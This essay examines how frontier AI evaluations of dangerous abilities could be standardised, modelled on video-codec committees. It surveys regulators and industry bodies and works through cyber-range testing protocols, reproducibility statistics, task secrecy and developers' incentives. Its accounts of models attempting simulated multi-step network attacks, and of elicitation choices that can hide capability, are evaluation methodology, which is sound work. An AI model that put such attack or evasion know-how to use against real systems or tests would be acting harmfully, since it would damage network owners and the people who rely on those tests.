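The joint committee of ISO and IEC that shared responsibility for H.264 also has an AI subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. MPEG's video work belongs to another subcommittee, which follows the same rules. OpenAI and other companies participate in SC 42.

SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023, specifies how an organisation should manage its use of AI. A company can be certified without providing any evidence of how dangerous its models are. The subcommittee's 42119 series is more relevant because it concerns testing. One part still in draft, 42119-8, covers the benchmarking and red teaming of language models. It will probably standardise procedures and terms more than specific test questions, because published questions can soon end up in a model's training data.

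Formal standardization is slow for AI evaluation. An ISO standard can take three years from project start to publication, whereas OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra about two months apart. A standard could still last if it described a procedure and left the tasks to a list that another body updated. The test files for H.264 are similarly in a separate document.

JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, writes standards to support the EU's AI Act. Once the EU has recognised a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Companies can comply in another way, but they then have to show that their method meets those requirements, so they have a strong reason to follow the standard even though it is voluntary.

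The European Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, record keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity. The committee missed the original deadline of April 2025. Its standards are mainly for systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that selects job applicants, not for testing whether a general model can help somebody attack a network.

A different part of the EU AI Act covers the most capable general models. Article 55 requires their developers to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but nobody has yet standardised a protocol for most types of dangerous ability.

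A code of practice, published in July 2025, partly fills this gap. Independent experts drafted it after consulting developers, researchers and other groups. Signing is voluntary. Developers that sign can use the code to show that they meet their duties under the Act, and those that don't must show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

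That chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as NAAIMES notes. An evaluation has internal validity if the score reflects the model rather than a fault in the test, and external validity if the result also holds outside the test. None of these requirements makes different companies' results comparable. Two developers could each satisfy the code with a sound, repeatable test of hacking ability and still publish scores that can't be compared.

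The ITU, which produced the video standards, has a smaller part in this work. It coordinates AI standards with ISO and IEC, but its own AI Recommendations, such as a 2019 framework for using machine learning in networks, mostly concern telecommunications and multimedia. None of them sets a test for the dangerous abilities of frontier models, and the ITU's stricter approval route would make it difficult to write one there.

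### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

The White House introduced a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 and a broader agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed the accord. Leong describes four tiers of oversight, under which companies promise to maintain several layers of internal controls, stress-test their systems and employ independent evaluators to audit new capabilities. The signatories also agreed that their boards would oversee this work.

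The accord is not legally binding, although CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reports a claim that it is morally binding. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. The White House was also considering turning the accord into regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

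A promise to use independent auditors does not make their audits comparable. Two companies would both keep the promise if one hired an auditor to run a question-and-answer test and the other hired one to attack a simulated network. The accord could still help bring about a common protocol, because it would give several companies a practical reason to want one.

Congress could make evaluation compulsory. Three major proposals for regulating frontier AI were under discussion in early December 2026, Transformer reported in "The strongest AI bills yet", but none was law. They were Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an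 advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

Any of these bills would make the test procedure much more important. A regulator that blocked a model would have to defend the test result against a developer with a lot of money at stake, whose lawyers would examine every choice of prompt, grader and budget. But legislators can create a regulator faster than anyone can develop a reliable test for it to use.

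### Industry bodies

Of the bodies described here, only MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, has a safety test that evaluators can already run in the same form on many models. It released the test, AILuminate, in December 2024. The test has more than 24,000 prompts in twelve hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm and weapons that could kill many people. Software checks whether each answer breaks the rules for its category.

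MLCommons then compares the proportion of unacceptable answers with that of a reference system based on freely available models. The table shows what grade another model would receive if the reference system gave unacceptable answers to 2 per cent of the prompts.

| Share of unacceptable answers | Compared with the reference | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 per cent | Fixed limit | Excellent |
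| 0.1 to 1 per cent | Less than half | Very Good |
| 1 to 3 per cent | Half to one and a half times | Good |
| 3 to 6 per cent | One and a half to three times | Fair |
| Above 6 per cent | More than three times | Poor |

The reference system serves the same purpose as the anchor in a codec test and has the same weakness. A better reference would lower a model's grade even if that model had not changed, so MLCommons has to tie each grade to a version of the test. AILuminate also measures only whether a system gives harmful answers to people's requests, not whether a model could break into a company's network.

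The Frontier Model Forum has worked on dangerous AI abilities since Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023. It publishes reports on its members' practices, such as its 2026 report on cyber thresholds. These reports help companies use the same terms and can show where their methods already agree, but they do not oblige members to run a particular test.

The Appia Foundation is meant to connect general standards with practical checks. The Linux Foundation (2026), which manages many shared software projects, launched it on 17 June 2026 with support from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Appia plans to write open specifications with test criteria and guidelines for assessors, according to *Google, Microsoft et OpenAI soutiennent l'initiative « Appia AI Standards »*. OpenAI expects these to give outside assessors reusable evidence when different organisations supply a model, the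 computers it runs on and the application built around it.

This could save a lot of repeated work. If a hospital bought an application built on somebody else's model, its assessor might be able to rely on an earlier check of the model and test only what the application added. But Appia intends to translate existing standards into criteria, and few standards cover the most dangerous abilities. Appia does not appear to have published a finished specification by early December.

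A more ambitious industry plan, to create an AI standards body, became public in September 2026. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had begun talks before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed the work, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

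Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

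The companies took FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms, as their model. FINRA is a private organisation, like the planned authority, but American law requires most brokerages that deal with the public to join it, and a government agency oversees its rules. FINRA can fine or expel its members. Stan reports that the AI companies also wanted federal oversight at first, but a draft presidential order failed to win enough support inside the administration. They then decided to go ahead without the government. They had not said what enforcement powers the authority would have, and it does not appear to have launched by early December.

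If the authority certifies auditors, it will need to decide what a competent auditor must be able to do. It could have candidates test the same model and then compare their results, which would also show how repeatable the test is. A certificate based only on qualifications and paperwork would be much less informative.

### Where each effort stands

The table is current as of early December 2026. "Fixes a test" means the document specifies tasks and scoring in enough detail for different evaluators to run the same evaluation.

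| Effort | Product | Who decides | Progress | Binding? | Fixes a test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Network | Best-practice guidance | Public bodies from nine countries and the EU | First document in July 2026; agents next | No | No |
| CAISI and NIST | Guidance on benchmarks (AI 800-2) | NIST, after public comment | Public draft in early 2026 | No | No |
| UK AISI | Best practice for frontier development | UK AISI, working with developers | Plan announced in October 2026 | No | Not yet |
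| White House accord | Company commitments | White House and signatories | Signed in September 2026 | No | No |
| Bills in Congress | Laws and a regulator | Congress | Three proposals; none is law | Would be | Would set up evaluations |
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | International standard (42119-8) | National standards bodies | Draft | Only through a law or contract | Probably procedures only |
| CEN and CENELEC | Standards for the AI Act | European national standards bodies | Behind the original schedule | No, but they can support legal compliance | Not for frontier dangers |
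| EU code of practice | Commitments for developers of general models | Independent experts wrote it; the EU assesses it | Published in July 2025 | Voluntary, but the duties in the Act are binding | No |
| ITU | AI Recommendations | Governments and other members | Mostly networks and multimedia | Only through a law or contract | Not for frontier dangers |
| MLCommons | Shared benchmark (AILuminate) | The consortium | In use since December 2024 | No | Yes, for harmful answers |
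| Frontier Model Forum | Reports on members' practices | Member companies | Publishing | No | No |
| Appia Foundation | Specifications for assessors | The foundation's participants | Launched in June 2026 | No | Intends to write test criteria |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Standards for tests, incidents and auditors | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first | Planned for launch by early 2027 | Not settled | Not settled |

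Several of these efforts depend on one another. The Network's guidance builds on NIST's draft, Appia needs standards it can translate, and UK AISI hopes to supply material for formal standards later. The same companies also appear in several rows. These overlaps make the documents less likely to contradict one another, but a company can take part in many of these efforts without accepting a test whose result might count against it.

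### Negotiated texts and tested proposals

MLCommons has run something close to a codec contest, though it tests speed rather than safety. In its MLPerf benchmarks, which began in 2018, companies measure how fast their equipment trains or runs a given AI model. Entrants in the "closed" division must all use an equivalent model and reach the same accuracy, while those in the "open" division may change the model. Entrants review one another's results before publication.

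The two divisions solve a problem that the Network's guidance leaves to each evaluator. The closed division compares equipment under equal conditions, while the open division shows what a company can achieve with more freedom. A safety protocol could likewise require testers to publish two scores, one from a standard set-up and one from the strongest elicitation they can manage.

MLPerf and AILuminate, however, compare products on a test that the organisers have fixed. To choose a good evaluation protocol, a committee would have to compare competing tests, as the Video Quality Experts Group did when it used the same clips to compare ten ways of predicting viewers' opinions. For AI, several organisations could submit methods for measuring hacking ability, and the organisers could apply them all to the same models to see which gave repeatable results and which missed abilities that the others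 found. None of the efforts in the table appears to have held such a contest.

The Network's joint testing exercises are the nearest equivalent in AI safety, since laboratories in several countries tried one procedure and found faults in it. They resemble the trials of the H.261 reference model more than the contest at Kurihama, because the laboratories did not compare rival procedures.

Most of the other documents are negotiated. SC 42's members comment on drafts and vote, NIST asks the public for comments, and the experts who wrote the EU code revised it after consultation. Another initiative, Evals-consensus, uses the Delphi method, in which experts typically answer the same questions in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. It will draw on people from government, universities, industry and evaluation practice, according to the AI Evaluation Digest's *2026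 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026).

Experts can settle many of the rules by negotiation, such as the definition of cheating or the requirement that a tester record the model's version. But they need experiments to find out how many attempts a hacking test needs before its score becomes stable, or whether an AI grader makes the same mistakes on two companies' models. The H.261 members similarly negotiated the common picture format, which had to be fair to two regions, but ran simulations to find out whether a two-dimensional code saved bits.

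## The codec process applied step by step to an evaluation protocol

A cyber range is a simulated computer network with planted weaknesses, where people or programs can practise attacks. One such range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In July 2026, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) used this range to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

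To turn a test of this kind into a shared protocol for measuring how far a model can get through a multi-step attack, a committee could follow the codec committees' procedure, from the first list of requirements to later revisions. Testers already have usable equivalents for several steps in this procedure. The largest gap is in comparing candidate protocols, because nobody has agreed what makes one better than another.

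### Requirements and a call for proposals

The requirements would start with an exact statement of what the score should measure. NAAIMES calls this the measurement construct and asks evaluators to define it before testing. "Hacking ability" is too vague, but a workable version might be "how often the model, with access to one machine and no human help, steals the target data from an undefended network of about 20 machines". If the committee changed "undefended" to "defended", it would need a different test.

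The committee would also have to set limits on cost, error and time. Time matters because government testers often get only brief access to an unreleased model, as a speaker explains in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. No organization appears to have written such a list for multi-step attacks. It would be harder to write than the H.261 list because nobody knows what score on a cyber range makes a model dangerous, while the codec engineers knew the capacity of a telephone line.

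A call for proposals would have several plausible entrants besides The Last Ones. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from Fudan University, describes an open set of eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines, plus 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. Its software runs the attacks and checks the results automatically. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* also tests multi-step attacks, but the company keeps the tasks private.

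Nobody has issued such a call. An entrant would need to supply the tasks, the harness, the grader, a cost estimate and instructions that another laboratory could follow. The committee could also accept a single component, such as a better grader, as the H.26L call allowed for codecs. But an entrant that shared its range would also reveal the answers, a problem that codec committees did not face when sharing test clips with competitors.

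### Common test conditions

The results for Kimi K3 show why the committee would have to fix the scoring rule early. On average, the model reached step 17, about 60 per cent as far as the most capable American models, which reached step 28.5. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, about a sixth as many as the two best models in earlier tests, which completed it in six and seven.

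Counting steps also treats them as equal, although the later ones need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses data from the same range but groups the 32 steps into nine milestones and has five attempts per model instead of ten. Each choice is reasonable, but readers cannot compare the results directly. The conditions would therefore have to specify the scoring rule, the number of attempts, the version of the range, the starting access, the tools, the token budget and whether the model's safeguards are on.

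The software for applying such conditions largely exists. Inspect is an open evaluation harness from UK AISI, and Singapore's Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese company) is a similar program. When three institutes jointly tested two models in 2025, they used Inspect's standard message and tool-call formats to handle differences between the models' own formats.

Report templates are more developed for other dangers than for cyberattacks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets minimum and full-credit requirements for reports on chemical and biological tests. For example, if an AI model grades the answers, the report must at least name that model. For full credit, it must also say whether anyone modified the model and, if so, briefly describe how. A committee could adapt most of these requirements to cyber ranges, adding items such as the starting access and whether defenders are present.

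### What would rank two protocols

Codec committees could rank two proposals by the number of bits each needed for equal picture quality. Attack protocols have no such common scale. If a model scores 40 per cent on one and 60 per cent on another, the scores do not show which test is better. A committee choosing between them would have to consider whether a laboratory gets the same result twice, whether different laboratories agree, whether the scores predict what models do outside the test, and how much each protocol costs to run.

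Repeatability and cost can be combined into one measure, the money a protocol needs to tell two models apart, which is close to "bits at equal quality". In this invented example, both protocols test the same weaker and stronger model. Each needs enough attempts to reduce the standard error of the gap between the models to a quarter of the gap.

| | Protocol A: short tasks | Protocol B: long attacks |
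|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $4 | $40 |
| Weaker model's success rate | 30 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Stronger model's success rate | 50 per cent | 80 per cent |
| Attempts needed per model | 184 | 15 |
| Total cost for both models | $1,472 | $1,200 |

For Protocol A, the gap is 20 points, and 184 attempts give a standard error of

√((0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 184) = 0.05, or 5 points.

Protocol B costs ten times as much per attempt but is cheaper overall, because it separates the models so clearly.

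A wide gap between the models' scores is useful only if it reflects a difference that matters. Protocol B would look just as efficient if all its tasks depended on one obscure program that happened to be covered in the stronger model's training data. The committee would also need evidence that the scores predict what models can do outside the test. This is the hardest evidence to get, because nobody can run a model against real companies to check.

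There are partial substitutes. Testers could run models against active defenders, or in security exercises on real networks whose owners have agreed to them. They could also count the previously unknown flaws that models find in real software, as the systems tested in *AgentCyberRange* found some in popular projects. The committee could then score a group of older models with each protocol and check which protocol's scores better matched this later evidence.

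Such a check could easily mislead. Newer models are better at almost everything, so nearly any test would appear to predict attacks if the comparison covered several years. The committee would have to compare models released at about the same time, which would leave only a few. Recorded attacks would also be a poor outcome measure, because they depend partly on a model's price, its safeguards and who uses it.

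A committee would do better to reject protocols that lack evidence of prediction, then choose among the rest mainly by agreement between laboratories, using cost to decide close cases. Merging the four criteria into one score would be a mistake because more attempts can improve repeatability but can't make an irrelevant task relevant.

### A reference protocol and its free parts

The winning protocol, or a combination of several, would become the reference protocol, and members would measure every proposed change against it. An early model for the written part is an example protocol from METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models. Like the Network's later guidance, it separates the tasks used for elicitation from those used for the final score. It also lists checks on the result and suggests safeguards for different scores. It is a complete procedure, but one organisation wrote it,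 and no committee updates it in rounds as the H.261 group updated its reference model.

The committee would then have to decide how much of the protocol to standardize. The codec standards specified the decoder and left most of the encoder's design open. The nearest equivalent would be to specify the tasks, the grading and the report, and leave the choice of elicitation methods open above a stated minimum.

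| Part of the protocol | Fixed for every tester | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Format, version and starting access | Nothing |
| Attempts | Number, and total tokens for each | How the agent spends its tokens |
| Elicitation | One run with a default agent | A second run with the tester's own prompts, tools or further training |
| Grading | Rules, grader and checks for cheating | Nothing |
| Reporting | Required details, logs and margins of error | Further analysis |

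The default agent is the program that gives the model its tools and instructions. To meet the minimum, a tester's own set-up would have to do at least as well as the default agent on a set of practice tasks. Otherwise, the tester could not present its second result as a serious attempt to find the model's limits.

Leaving elicitation methods out of the standard has much the same advantage as leaving out the encoder. H.261 encoders could improve without a new standard, and elicitation methods also change faster than a committee can write standards. According to UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks, so a single compulsory prompt would favour some models over others. It would also represent only one kind of attacker, although real attackers differ in skill and computing power.

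The analogy is weaker here because bad elicitation is harder to notice than bad encoding. Customers can see the ugly pictures a bad encoder produces, but a low score caused by bad elicitation looks the same as a harmless model's score. UK AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance by as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training computation would have. With so much of the elicitation left to each tester, two testers' scores for one model could differ by more than one tester's scores for two models.

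The boundary between what the protocol fixes and what it leaves free is also easy to blur. An agent program could start five copies of the model and submit the result from whichever one succeeded. The model would then get five attempts but be recorded as making one, so the protocol would have to limit the total tokens per attempt as well as the number of attempts.

These objections are serious, but they apply more to a single score with free elicitation than to the split between a default run and a free run. The two runs would work like MLPerf's closed and open divisions, with the default run for comparing models and the free run for estimating what an attacker could achieve. A protocol with only the default run would be easier to enforce, but it would probably underestimate the most capable models, which matter most.

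### Core experiments

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest thing to a core experiment in AI testing, the cyber part of the International Network's third joint exercise. UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two freely available models, E and F, on two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and Intercode. They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each institute then changed some settings one at a time, keeping the rest at the baseline, much as a laboratory changed one element of the H.261 reference model.

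Doubling the token budget produced almost no extra successes. The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Removing a single tool had little effect because the models found other ways to do the tasks. In the detailed analysis, model E did worse at high temperature settings, which make a model's output more random, while model F was largely unaffected. The summary of findings swaps the two models, an error that a second laboratory repeating the experiment would probably have caught.

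A committee could use these results to choose a first set of conditions but could not rely on them for long. The models solved only about a tenth of the Cybench tasks, and a larger budget does not help a model that cannot make progress. In UK AISI's separate tests, stronger models attempting longer attacks made large gains between 10 million and 100 million tokens. Unlike the H.261 group's finding that a code saved bits, a result about how many tokens a test needs may stop being true when a better model appears. The committee would therefore have to repeat some core experiments every year or so.

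The exercise also lacked a second laboratory to check each result. The institutes divided the settings among themselves, whereas MPEG accepted a change only after at least two companies reported similar gains. This division also makes it hard to separate the effect of a setting from the effect of the institute that tested it. The published statistical analysis included the settings, tasks and AI models as variables, but not the institutes.

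### How to measure disagreement between laboratories

Other fields have a standard method for this problem. ISO 5725, *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results*, is a series of standards for checking a measurement method, such as a chemical test that many laboratories use. It divides accuracy into two parts. Trueness is how close the average of many results comes to the true or accepted value, and precision is how close the results are to each other.

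Precision has two extremes. ISO's 1994 edition defines repeatability as precision when the same operator in the same laboratory tests identical items with the same method and equipment within a short time. Reproducibility is precision when different laboratories, with different operators and equipment, test identical items with the same method. Takeshita, Morita and Suzuki (2026), in *Bootstrap-based estimation and inference for measurement precision under ISO 5725*, set out the basic model:

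Y = μ + L + E,

where Y is one result, μ is the overall average, L is the laboratory's own tendency to score high or low, and E is the random error within a laboratory. The variances (squared standard deviations) then add up:

reproducibility variance = between-laboratory variance + repeatability variance.

The following example uses invented figures to apply this to an attack protocol. Five laboratories test the same model. Each draws 200 tasks at random from a large common pool and runs the model once on each task. The tasks would have to be fairly short pieces of an attack, since a complete range such as The Last Ones counts as only one task.

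| Laboratory | Success rate (per cent) | Difference from average | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | −9 | 81 |
| 2 | 38 | −2 | 4 |
| 3 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 44 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 47 | 7 | 49 |

The average is 40 per cent. The squared differences from it add up to 150, and dividing by one less than the number of laboratories gives an observed variance of 150 / 4 = 37.5 squared points.

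Some of this spread is luck, because each laboratory drew different tasks and the model does not always succeed at the same one. For a success rate of 40 per cent and 200 tasks, the expected variance from sampling is

40 × 60 / 200 = 12 squared points.

The remaining 25.5 squared points are the estimated between-laboratory variance. Its square root is about 5, so a typical laboratory's score is about 5 points above or below the others for reasons unrelated to the model or the draw. If the laboratories did not really differ, a spread this wide would occur about 1.4 per cent of the time.

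Running more tasks would do little to solve the problem. If each laboratory ran 800 tasks instead of 200, the sampling variance would fall to 3, but the laboratory effect would remain. The standard deviation of a single laboratory's result would fall only from 6.1 to 5.3 points, at four times the cost. Finding out why laboratories 1 and 5 are 16 points apart would be much more useful. Those two laboratories could first grade each other's logs and, if the gap remained, run each other's agent programs.

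The example also shows how to compare published scores. ISO's reproducibility limit is the amount within which two laboratories' results for the same thing should agree 95 per cent of the time. Here it is about 2.8 × 6.1 = 17 points. If one company reported 33 per cent for its model and another reported 47 per cent for a rival, the 14-point gap would be within this limit, so it would not show that the second model was more capable. If a single laboratory had tested both, the limit would be about 2.8 × 3.5 = 10 points, and the same gap would be good evidence of a difference.

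Five laboratories are too few to measure the laboratory effect precisely. If the results are normally distributed, as is usually assumed, the 95 per cent interval for the effect runs from about 1 to 17 points. ISO warned in 1994 that its 95 per cent limits, though still useful, could be considerably off with fewer than 30 laboratories, and the International Network has only ten members. In simulations, Takeshita and colleagues got the most reliable intervals by resampling the laboratories first and then the results within each, but even this method did worse with very few laboratories.

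Trueness is harder to assess. A chemist can check a method on a sample of known content, but no model's true hacking ability is known. The committee could only adopt a consensus value from its own joint experiments, which ISO's definition of an accepted reference value allows.

### Cross-checks in practice

Detailed cross-checks are possible for simpler tests. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) proposes a common format for evaluation results. To try it out, the project reran three models on fourteen sets of questions from HELM, an established collection of benchmarks, and compared the scores with the official records question by question. On one set, about 92 per cent of the scores matched, which was consistent with random variation in the models' answers. On another, no comparison was possible because the official run and the new one had selected different examples from the same instructions, which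 the average scores alone would not have revealed.

Long attacks are harder to compare, since two runs can diverge at the first command. Laboratories also get few chances to make such comparisons. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found three joint exercises by the International Network, the last in July 2025. The United States did not take part in the third. UK AISI and CAISI worked together on Kimi K3, but they published one set of results, so readers cannot tell whether the agencies would have reached the same figures separately.

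Freely available models such as Kimi K3 are best for cross-checks, because the developer of a closed model may change the version or withdraw access before the second laboratory has finished.

### Who holds the tasks

A common pool of tasks needs an owner and a custodian. Open tasks, like those in *AgentCyberRange*, let anyone repeat the test, while private tasks, like Irregular's, are less likely to end up in a model's training data. A committee could use both. It would own the rules and the task format and publish a practice set, while an independent custodian would hold the scoring tasks and release them to approved laboratories. The custodian would publish tasks when it retired them so that anyone could check their quality.

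The custodian would also have to decide which tasks each laboratory gets. If five laboratories each draw 200 tasks at random from a pool of 2,000, they will use about 41 per cent of the pool in one round, compared with 10 per cent if they all receive the same 200. Giving every laboratory the same tasks also fits ISO 5725 better, because in the 2025 edition of its part on repeatability and reproducibility, each laboratory measures the same sample several times. With identical tasks, differences between laboratories cannot come from the draw. The disadvantage is that an unusually easy set would raise every laboratory's score together, and nobody would notice from the spread of scores.

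Tasks are also hard to keep secret because a tester who uses a closed model over the internet sends the text of every task to the developer's computers. The custodian could require the developer to delete the text, but deletion is difficult to verify. It could instead require the developer to let the model run on the custodian's machines, but the developer would then have to hand over its most valuable property. Codec committees did not have this problem, because a proposer could see the test clips without learning how to fake a good picture.

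### Conformance testing

Conformance testing for H.264 used test bitstreams to check that a decoder followed the standard. The equivalent for an evaluation protocol would check that a laboratory had set up and graded the test correctly, whatever model it was testing. In place of bitstreams, the committee could supply a scripted attacker, a program that sends a fixed series of commands known to complete the attack. If the script fails in a new laboratory, the fault is in that laboratory's copy of the range.

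This would catch a common problem. In the Network's exercise, Seah and colleagues found signs of faults, such as missing files, in the logs of 13 per cent of model E's failed attempts on Intercode and 40 per cent of model F's. The tasks could still be solved by other routes, but the faults may have lowered the scores.

The committee could also supply recorded attempts with agreed grades, so that each laboratory could check its grader. Finally, every laboratory would run the same freely available model and see whether its score fell within the reproducibility limit. No shared package of this kind appears to exist for multi-step attacks. Even a good package would have gaps, because a capable model may find a route into the network that the designers didn't anticipate, and neither the script nor the recorded attempts would show how to grade it.

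### Approval and revision

The natural place for formal approval of the procedure is the draft standard ISO/IEC 42119-8. MLCommons says two other parts of that series already cite its benchmarks as examples. The members who voted on H.264 could read the whole standard, but most members voting on an attack protocol would have to vote without seeing the scoring tasks. They would need a report from a few trusted reviewers who had seen them.

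Approval would also have to allow for tests becoming outdated quickly. GPT-5.5 was only the second model to complete The Last Ones, in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By the time of the Kimi K3 test, four closed models had completed it. When most leading models can finish a range, it no longer distinguishes between them, and the committee needs a harder one. Yet *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of people who develop safety benchmarks, finds no established norms for when to revise or retire a test. These developers often do not know whether anyone uses their benchmarks, so they have little reason to maintain them.

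The committee could decide in advance when to replace a range, for example once three models complete it in nine of ten attempts. It would then need to make the old and new scores comparable. The simplest way is to run several models on both versions, much as the H.261 group compared each new reference model with the last.

CAISI already uses a more flexible method, based on item response theory, which comes from educational testing. It estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, so models can be placed on one scale even if they did not all take the same tasks. On CAISI's scale, a model with 400 more points than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. If the lower-scoring model has a 20 per cent chance, its odds are 1 to 4, so the higher-scoring model has odds of 10 to 4, or a 71 per cent chance.

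The scale's reliability depends on how much the tests overlap. CAISI placed Kimi K3 on it using only one benchmark of 41 tasks, so its position is less certain than the other models' positions. That benchmark also covers only one part of an attack, writing code that exploits a known flaw. A committee that replaced its ranges every year would have to keep enough old tasks in each new version to make scores comparable, and those tasks are the most likely to be in future models' training data.

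## Whether developers would agree to a shared protocol, and whether it would keep working

A well-designed protocol is useful only if developers adopt it and its results stay meaningful once they do. Codec makers had a strong commercial reason to keep to their agreement, but AI developers have a weaker one, and some could gain by breaking a shared protocol.

### Two kinds of agreement

Suppose two videophone makers have each developed a format. Each cell of the table shows the first maker's profit, then the second's.

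| | Second maker uses format A | Second maker uses format B |
|---|---|---|
| First maker uses format A | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| First maker uses format B | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Each maker wants its own format to win, so they may argue for years. But once both use format A, the second maker earns 2 by keeping to it and nothing by going back to B, so nobody has to police the agreement. Game theorists call this a coordination problem.

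Suppose two AI developers each choose between a strict test of dangerous abilities and a lax one. The strict test costs more and may delay a release. But if both use it, both gain from public trust and from a lower risk that a rival's model causes a disaster.

| | Second developer tests strictly | Second developer tests laxly |
|---|---|---|
| First developer tests strictly | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First developer tests laxly | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

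The first developer does better with the lax test whatever the second does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the second tests strictly, and 2 instead of 1 if the second tests laxly. The second developer is in the same position, so both test laxly and get 2, although each would get 3 if both tested strictly. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to test strictly does not solve it, because each developer gains by breaking the promise.

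Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, draw much the same distinction from the literature on standards and from interviews with 50 experts. Companies need little encouragement to adopt standards that let products connect, but they usually need pressure from regulators, customers or public opinion to adopt standards that protect other people from harm. One company's AI model seldom has to connect to another's, whereas railway companies need a common gauge. The interviewees said that, apart from exceptions such as ISO/IEC 42001, few companies had adopted the international AI standards. Roberts and Ziosi studied standards for fairness in language models and do not present the case as representative, but their argument about incentives applies at least as well to tests of dangerous abilities.

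The two tables exaggerate the contrast. Codec agreements were not fully self-enforcing, since some patent owners stayed out of the pools. AI developers may also fear a disaster enough to prefer strict testing as long as their rivals do it too. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks because of concerns about AI improving itself. No rule required the delay, but one short delay is weak evidence of what a company would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

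Repetition could also help. Suppose each developer tests strictly until the other cheats, and laxly from then on. A developer that cheats gains 1 in the first round (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3). Cheating therefore leaves it no better off if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. This works only if developers can see how strictly their rivals test and care about later rounds. A company that expects one release to give it a decisive lead may not care about them.

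### What could make strict testing pay

In the second table, an outside penalty of more than 1 for lax testing would make strict testing the better choice whatever the other developer does. The penalty must be larger if lax testing can go undetected. If only one lax test in ten is detected, the penalty must exceed 10, more than twice the best payoff in the table.

Buyers could impose part of this cost. Yoo (2026) argues in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* that companies building on someone else's model need assurance that it works, and that the company selling the final product has a strong incentive to check because it bears most of the liability. Yoo concedes that industry may capture voluntary standards or compete to weaken them, but says government rules have the same faults.

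The argument is convincing for harms that fall on the buyer. A hospital suffers if a model misreads patient records, so it will pay for evidence of reliability. But it loses nothing if the same model helps a criminal attack a different hospital. Roberts and Ziosi add that AI customers are spread over many industries, so few customers are large enough to demand a certificate from a developer, as a supermarket chain can from its suppliers.

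Insurers have created testing regimes before. In the 1890s, American fire insurers paid for the early work of Underwriters' Laboratories, which tested electrical equipment, because they had to pay for the fires it started. Fires were common enough for insurers to estimate the risk. They have no comparable record of AI models helping people attack power grids, and may exclude that risk from their policies.

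Legal liability makes a developer pay for harm to strangers, but only up to what the developer owns. If a company worth $100 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can expect to pay at most $1 billion. Liability therefore deters ordinary accidents better than catastrophes. Passing a recognised test could also help a company show in court that it took reasonable care, so liability gives developers a reason to join a protocol, but also to lobby for an easy one.

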